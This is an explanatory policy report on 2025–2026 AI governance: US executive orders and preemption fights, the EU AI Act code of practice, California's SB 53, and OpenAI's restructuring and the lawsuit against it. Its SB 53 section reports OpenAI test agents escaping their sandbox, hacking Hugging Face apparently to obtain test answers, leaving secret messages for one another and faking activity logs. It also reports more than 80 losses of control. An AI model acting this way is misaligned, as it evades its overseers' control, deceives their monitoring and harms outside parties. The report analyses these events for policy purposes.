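Other agencies now handle much of the sensitive testing. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up a classified process for measuring how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency helps set the threshold and decides which models meet it. The government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access before they release such a model to selected partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside can catch mistakes when one official both sets the standard and applies it. The White House finished the voluntary framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It is fair to keep the details of a hacking test secret because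 they could help attackers, but that is a weak case for withholding the rules that companies have agreed to follow.

In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Critics told the Associated Press that political appointees might soften the centre's findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre influence and money.

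### The AI Action Plan

On 23 July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which Trump had ordered in January. The R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan* (2025) counts more than 90 policy goals in the plan, covering innovation, infrastructure and international policy. None binds a company, and agencies had to turn each goal into a rule, grant or contract before it had any effect.

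The deregulatory measures received most of the attention. The plan directed agencies to find and remove federal rules that slow AI down, and to review investigations the Federal Trade Commission had opened under Biden. It directed NIST to delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risk. Federal agencies were to buy language models only from developers whose systems were "objective" and free of ideological bias. The plan also called for faster permits for data centres, support for open-weight models, and agencies to consider a state's AI laws when deciding how to spend discretionary funds.

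Other passages resemble Biden-era policy. The plan acknowledges that developers do not fully understand how their models produce a given output, which makes the models hard to trust in defence and other high-stakes work. It therefore proposes research on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control and robustness against attack. The Pentagon's research agency DARPA would lead this work, with help from CAISI and the National Science Foundation. CAISI would also work with developers to test frontier models for cyber, chemical, biological, nuclear and explosives risks. Federally funded laboratories would have to order synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their customers. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan* describes the investment in interpretability and control as central to the plan and many of the plan's provisions as part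 of a bipartisan consensus.

The reversal was nearly complete on legal duties but much less complete on research. Under the plan, the government was still concerned about the dangers that had led to Biden's reporting duty, but it relied on developers to volunteer the information. That works as long as companies want to cooperate, which is least certain when a test result would delay a valuable release.

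### Congress refuses to block state laws

With no federal duties left, new ones were most likely to come from the states. On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives had passed a budget bill with a clause that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. This is *preemption*, the displacement of state law by federal law, but the clause included no federal rules to replace the state ones.

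Senate rules made the ban harder to pass. Republicans were using a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority but excludes provisions without a real effect on federal spending. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas therefore rewrote the ban so that states would have to suspend their AI laws to get a share of $500 million in new funding. Forty state attorneys general, from both parties, had already objected to the House version. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, which protects musicians from AI imitations, agreed with Cruz on a five-year version with exceptions. She then decided the exceptions were too weak and moved to delete the whole clause.

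The Senate deleted the proposed ban on state AI regulation on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Cruz voted for deletion after his compromise collapsed, so the margin overstates how many senators wanted states to regulate AI. The vote did show that a ban without a federal standard could not pass.

Trump tried again in November, urging Republicans to put preemption into the annual defence bill or pass it separately. They left it out of the defence bill in early December. According to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*, they had earlier talked him out of releasing a draft executive order so they could look for a bill to include the measure in.

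### The order of 11 December

Trump signed the order anyway, and the Federal Register published it as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). An executive order cannot displace state law. Under the Constitution, state law gives way to the Constitution itself, to treaties and to acts of Congress, including rules that agencies make with powers Congress gave them. An order is only an instruction from the president to federal officials. Executive Order 14365 therefore works indirectly:

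- The Attorney General had 30 days to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Secretary had 90 days, until 11 March 2026, to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. It had to include laws that make models alter truthful outputs, and laws that may force companies to disclose information in breach of the Constitution.
- States on the list would lose some of their remaining money from a $42 billion federal broadband programme, namely the funds not needed for building networks. Agencies would also consider making other grants depend on a state's promise not to enforce its AI laws.
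- The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national disclosure standard that overrides state ones, and the Federal Trade Commission would explain when its ban on deceptive practices does so.

The disclosure category matters most for frontier safety, because laws such as California's SB 53 mostly require companies to publish and report information. The order's exceptions for child safety, data centres and a state's own use of AI apply only to the bill that Trump's advisers were to draft for Congress, so the task force can still sue over laws in those areas.

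Each route has a legal weakness. The order suggests arguing that state laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. In 2023, however, the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the farmers it affected were in other states. Conditions on grants must stay within what Congress has authorised, and the Senate had just rejected such a condition. It is also doubtful that Congress ever gave the communications regulator power over AI models. Even so, a threat to sue or withhold money can make a legislature hesitate.

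Trump argues for a single rule because 50 sets of requirements burden companies, especially start-ups, and because states end up regulating people beyond their borders. The second point has some merit, since a developer usually sells the same model everywhere and the strictest large state can therefore set the rule for people who never voted for its legislature. Supporters of state action answer that Congress had passed no safety rules to replace the state rules that would be removed, and that states can act faster and learn from each other's mistakes. The start-up argument is weak against frontier safety laws, because hardly any start-up can afford to train a model with 10²⁶ operations. It is stronger against laws that cover every business using AI to hire staff or grant loans.

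The first target was a Colorado law of that second kind. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued the state over the law's requirement that companies prevent "algorithmic discrimination", and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. The department argued that the law denied people equal protection because it made companies guard against unequal outcomes but exempted efforts to increase diversity. This argument has little bearing on safety laws, which do not sort people into groups. Colorado replaced the law with a narrower one in May.

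### The federal bills of 2026

Congress then began considering preemption alongside federal safety rules. In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a House draft, *The Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), covering transparency, independent audits and whistleblower protection. In exchange, it would override state laws on AI model development for three years. A safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Later that month, a House committee advanced Obernolte's separate bill to establish CAISI in law, which would make it harder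 for a future secretary to abolish.

Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the preemption of state laws after seven weeks of comments and introduced the revised bill in July as *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). The largest developers would have to publish safety frameworks, submit to outside audits and report critical incidents to a new Commerce Department official. The bill defines catastrophic risk, its central term, as a contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. It borrowed those thresholds from California's SB 53.

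A draft Senate bill in September would impose a duty of care on AI companies, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against harm, and let the government block unsafe models, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Biden's order had not given officials the power to stop a release. The bill would also override state AI laws.

On 19 November three House members, two Democrats and a Republican, outlined the SAFE AI Act, a bill that would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The bill would leave stronger state laws in place, and Sara Jacobs, one of the three, called it "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

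By early December 2026 Congress had passed none of these proposals, and state laws remained in force. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take over in January, when all unfinished bills expire. Congress now looks unlikely to preempt state laws without setting safety rules of its own, but it is unclear whether any federal rules would replace state laws or add to them.

### The European code of practice

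The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Bans on a few uses, such as social scoring, took effect in February 2025, and duties for developers of general-purpose models followed on 2 August. These developers must document their models and respect copyright, with some exemptions for open models. Those whose models carry "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. DeepSeek-V3 falls below both thresholds, but the Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk because of its abilities.

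The Act states these duties in general terms. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published on 10 July 2025, explains how a company can fulfil them. Independent experts wrote it, Bengio among them, after consulting about a thousand companies, researchers and campaign groups. The transparency chapter provides a standard form on which developers describe a model's design, training data and energy use. In the copyright chapter, they promise not to break through paywalls when collecting data, to obey websites' machine-readable refusals and to deal with complaints. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, and takes a developer through the following steps:

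1. Write a safety framework that sets out in advance which levels of risk are acceptable and what the company will do as a model approaches them.
2. Identify the model's risks. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.
3. Analyse each risk by testing the model, working out how harm could come about, and estimating its likelihood and severity. Outside evaluators must take part unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find qualified ones.
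4. Compare the results with the levels in the framework, leaving a margin for error. If the risk is too high, the company must add safeguards and test again, or else restrict, withhold or withdraw the model.
5. Send the Commission's AI Office a report that justifies the decision to release.
6. Keep watching after release and report serious incidents by fixed deadlines: two days for major disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as the theft of weights, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

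Much of this resembles the voluntary frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul, with the main addition that a regulator sees their reasoning. The main weakness is that each company proposes its own level of acceptable risk in the first step, so two companies could judge the same test result differently.

Signing is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply either way. A company that signs can prove compliance by following the code, while one that refuses must show that its own methods are adequate and can expect more questions. The Commission also promised that during the first year it would treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every commitment. It said it might consider their commitments when setting fines.

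The first list of signatories, at the start of August 2025, had 26 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. No large Chinese developer was on it, and Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty, went far beyond the Act and would hold back European companies building on these models. xAI signed only the safety chapter. It praised the aim of promoting safety but considered the copyright terms an overreach and other parts harmful to innovation. Its choice weakens the common assumption that companies object most to safety duties. xAI must still meet the Act's transparency and copyright duties by other means, and Meta must do the same for those and the safety duties.

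### The digital omnibus and the start of enforcement

In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause parts of the AI Act for two years. On 19 November the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to EU digital law. Its most important change to the AI Act was to delay the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides on credit, because the technical standards that companies needed were late. The deadline for these systems would move from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and the deadline for AI built into regulated products would move from August 2027 to as late as August 2028. In May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to fix the deadlines at the later dates.

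The proposal did not change the safety duties for general-purpose models. It would strengthen the AI Office by putting it in charge of applications that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Critics called the package a retreat under American and industry pressure. It would delay the rules for high-risk systems, but Brussels kept to its timetable for frontier models.

The Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Meta's maximum fine, based on its 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion, would be about $4.9 billion. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models they released before August 2025 into compliance.

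## SB 53 and OpenAI's restructuring: California's rules and their first tests

While the federal government tried to stop states from regulating AI, California, home to many of the leading AI companies, passed a law on frontier models in 2025. The legislature had passed a stricter bill, SB 1047 by state senator Scott Wiener, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

### From SB 1047 to "trust but verify"

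SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. It would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training and to be able to shut the whole system down, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the later bill. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

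Eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Newsom that the bill's concerns were "hypothetical", the San Francisco news site Mission Local reports, and OpenAI's leaders also opposed it. Newsom gave other reasons in his veto message. He argued that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to large models even when people used them for basic tasks. The law he eventually signed is lighter, but it still covers only the largest models, which was his first objection to the vetoed bill.

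Newsom asked three experts, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to lead a study of what the state should do. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) published the result in June 2025 as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. They endorsed no particular bill. They reasoned that AI companies know far more about their models than anyone else does, so the state should draw on that expertise, make the companies disclose their risks and safeguards, and give outsiders ways to check the claims. They called this approach "trust but verify" and pointed to the tobacco industry, which had concealed what it knew about smoking and cancer. The checks they favoured were outside evaluations, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harmful incidents.

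Wiener based SB 53 on this report, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (enacted) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Reasonable measures against critical harm, before training | A published framework whose content the company chooses |
| Dangerous models | Ban on release | No ban |
| Full shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
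| Outside audits | Every year | None |
| Changes to who is covered | A new state board | The legislature, on a state agency's advice |
| Owners of computing clusters | Duty to check customers | No duty |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the training compute, 30% for repeat offences | $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes, for a narrow group of employees |

For a model with $100 million of training compute, SB 1047's maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million. Legislators also weakened SB 53 shortly before the final vote by removing audits that would have started in 2030, taking contractors out of the whistleblower rules and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Some summaries still give the $10 million figure. Anthropic supported the bill, while two industry groups, the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership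 Group, opposed it.

### What the law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's V3 would fall far below the threshold. Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", defined as covered developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

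A large developer must publish a safety framework for managing *catastrophic risk*. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to harm on the scale that the FRONTIER Act later copied: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The model must have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
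- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model's abilities could pose such a risk, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased weights. SB 53 sets no minimum standard for any of this, but it makes the company's published commitments legally binding. The company can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

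Every covered developer must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, giving basic facts such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They can redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe what kind of material they removed and why.

Companies may use a powerful model themselves long before they sell it. Large developers must therefore send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

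All covered developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The report to the state need only give the incident's date, a short description, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it involved internal use.

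SB 53 also bars developers from punishing certain employees who report a breach of the act or a substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports and give the employee who made the report monthly updates. If an employee sues and shows that reporting contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

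Only the attorney general can seek the civil penalty, and only from large developers.

### Disclosure without audits

Critics object most to the lack of audits. A company must disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, but it can lawfully report that none were. Because the law doesn't require outside evaluation, which Bommasani and colleagues had named as a key instrument, it relies much more on trusting companies than on verifying their claims.

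SB 53's whistleblower rules cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so they don't protect an engineer who comes across a danger while doing other work. An older California law still protects any employee who reports a breach of the law, but a serious danger may not involve breaking any law.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by a group that includes several people behind the California Report, defends SB 53 as a way out of the evidence dilemma. It argues that disclosure now will give legislators the evidence they need to write better rules later. It accepts that California still needs stronger outside evaluation and fuller information about serious incidents.

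That defence is reasonable for a first law, but it depends on companies disclosing what matters and on someone checking their disclosures. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August 2026 that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. The state's first summary of incident reports is not due until 2027.

Published frameworks let outsiders compare companies and notice when they weaken their commitments. The Future of Life Institute, which grades nine leading developers in its AI Safety Index, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger levels, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. SB 53 allows such changes if the company explains them in time.

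New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 followed California's SB 53. Both require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents and define the term exactly as SB 53 does, so any gap in California's definition exists in all three states.

### Was the Hugging Face intrusion a critical safety incident?

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to find the answers to the test. SB 53 obliged OpenAI to report this only if it met one of four definitions:

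1. *Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.* The intrusion injured nobody.
2. *A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.* The models' conduct was of a listed kind, since it was a cyberattack without human oversight and an escape from the developer's control. The harm was far below 50 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage.
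3. *Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or injury.* OpenAI did lose control, but again nobody was hurt.
4. *A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring.* This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the deception definition could apply, because it alone does not require actual harm. Soon after the incident, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined that definition's conditions in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, an analysis for the Institute for Law and AI. They could not tell whether the models had deceived OpenAI or had just used every available means to solve the task. Later evidence points to deception. According to Mission Local, METR reported in late August that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of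 their activity logs.

The law's exception for tests probably does not help OpenAI. KQED reported that the law exempts the kind of evaluation the company was running. But the exception covers only tests designed to get a model to deceive its developer, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking.

The remaining condition is increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena considered it the hardest to meet because the damage was small and far from mass harm. But this definition depends on what the behaviour shows about future risk, so the small damage is not decisive. Models that evade monitoring and attack another company without instructions provide at least some evidence of increased risk. The case for a duty to report is therefore stronger than it looked in July, though a court could still decide either way.

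State officials disagreed. On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold". METR had not yet published its findings on the logs. A spokesperson later said the law was never meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

Arnold and Llerena identify a problem with SB 53's design. Incident reports are meant to start investigations, but a company must often investigate an incident before it can tell whether a model was deceptive or more dangerous than expected. They propose requiring reports of incidents that are unexpected or reveal advanced abilities in dangerous fields, even if they do no harm. Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, believes it would have covered the intrusion. He has an interest in saying so, but the bill's audits and precautions would at least have applied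 before anyone was hurt. OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, has since called for a stronger SB 53.

### The Midas Project's complaints

The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking the promises that SB 53 makes binding. The first complaint, in February 2026, concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model that OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for models with this rating against misaligned behavior, such as hiding their abilities or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

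OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. The company conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that, without a definitive test of long-range autonomy, it had relied on indirect tests and expert judgement. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, thought the wording was clear.

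The dispute exposes a weakness in letting companies write their own rules, because vague rules are easier to follow. OpenAI broke no promise if it only clarified what the framework had always meant, but if it changed the rule, it had to publish the new version with a justification. The attorney general's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating.

The second complaint, in September, is harder to answer. In May OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework to meet the requirements of SB 53. In it, OpenAI promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. None of the safety reports for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra mentions a tier, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model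 releases* (Forlini, 2026).

OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and said the newer document explained how its practices met specific legal requirements. But the Midas Project points out that the older framework has no assessment for loss of control, the danger OpenAI had just encountered. The question here is mostly whether a promised assessment exists, and much less how to interpret an unclear sentence. Even if OpenAI assigned the tiers privately, it should have summarised the results in its transparency reports.

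Even if the attorney general proved a violation for each of the three releases, the penalty would be at most $3 million. If OpenAI were found to have broken its own safety rules, the damage to its reputation would probably hurt it more than the penalty.

### Who controls OpenAI

California also has more influence over OpenAI than over any other frontier developer, because OpenAI began as a charity. Its founders set it up in 2015 as a Delaware non-profit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. It later raised money through a for-profit subsidiary, and in 2024 it planned to end the non-profit's oversight of that business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it holds charitable assets, reviewed the plan. Under pressure from them, OpenAI agreed in 2025 to keep the non-profit in control.

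The restructuring went ahead in October 2025. The non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation, which holds about 26% of the business, a stake then worth $130 billion, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Microsoft, employees and other investors own the rest. The business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, meaning a for-profit company with a stated public purpose that its directors normally balance against shareholders' interests.

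The foundation controls the company despite its minority stake because it holds a special class of shares. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the agreement between OpenAI and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, gives the foundation's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and the power to remove them. The agreement also includes stricter safety terms than those of an ordinary public benefit corporation:

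- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission. They may not take shareholders' financial interests into account.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk limits.
- The committee's chair sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's, though the chair can attend all the company's board meetings.
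- OpenAI must give Bonta 21 days' notice before the foundation consents to a change in the company's mission or ownership, or in the foundation's right to appoint directors.

The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists much the same commitments. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigned over the restructuring, counts 20 concessions and considers the duty to put the mission first the most important.

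The power to halt a release goes well beyond SB 53, which gives no one that power. Its value depends on the foundation's independence, but the agreement requires only two of the foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, to stay off the company's board. The rest can serve on both boards, so largely the same people may be supervising themselves. CalMatters asked OpenAI what would protect the foundation's independence and received no reply. The foundation's board can also give up its special shares. Bonta would get advance notice, but the agreement gives him no express veto.

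### California sues OpenAI

Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident in September 2026 and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September. He said he was also watching whether AI companies complied with state laws on consumer protection, competition, data security, privacy and civil rights, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report.

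On 16 November Bonta sued the foundation and the company. The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law as legal grounds. It doesn't cite SB 53 or the restructuring agreement. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, and endangered anyone with a computer connected to the internet.

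Some of his allegations are also relevant to SB 53 and the restructuring agreement, which he did not cite. He accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies, which could violate SB 53 if those policies were part of its published framework. He also accuses it of putting growth before safety, which the agreement was supposed to prevent.

The older laws have practical advantages for Bonta. SB 53 provides only for a penalty, while under the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance law a court can order OpenAI to change how it tests models. He also does not have to show that the intrusion met the definition of a critical safety incident. The fines are smaller, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so 400 violations would match one maximum penalty under SB 53. But he is also asking for any profits OpenAI made from the alleged violations, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI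 over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

OpenAI said in August that it was isolating its tests better, restricting their internet access and adding monitoring. According to the complaint, it has since admitted to Bonta's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 cases. If that is right, California learned the scale of the problem from an investigation into one widely reported intrusion rather than from the reporting system it had created a year earlier.
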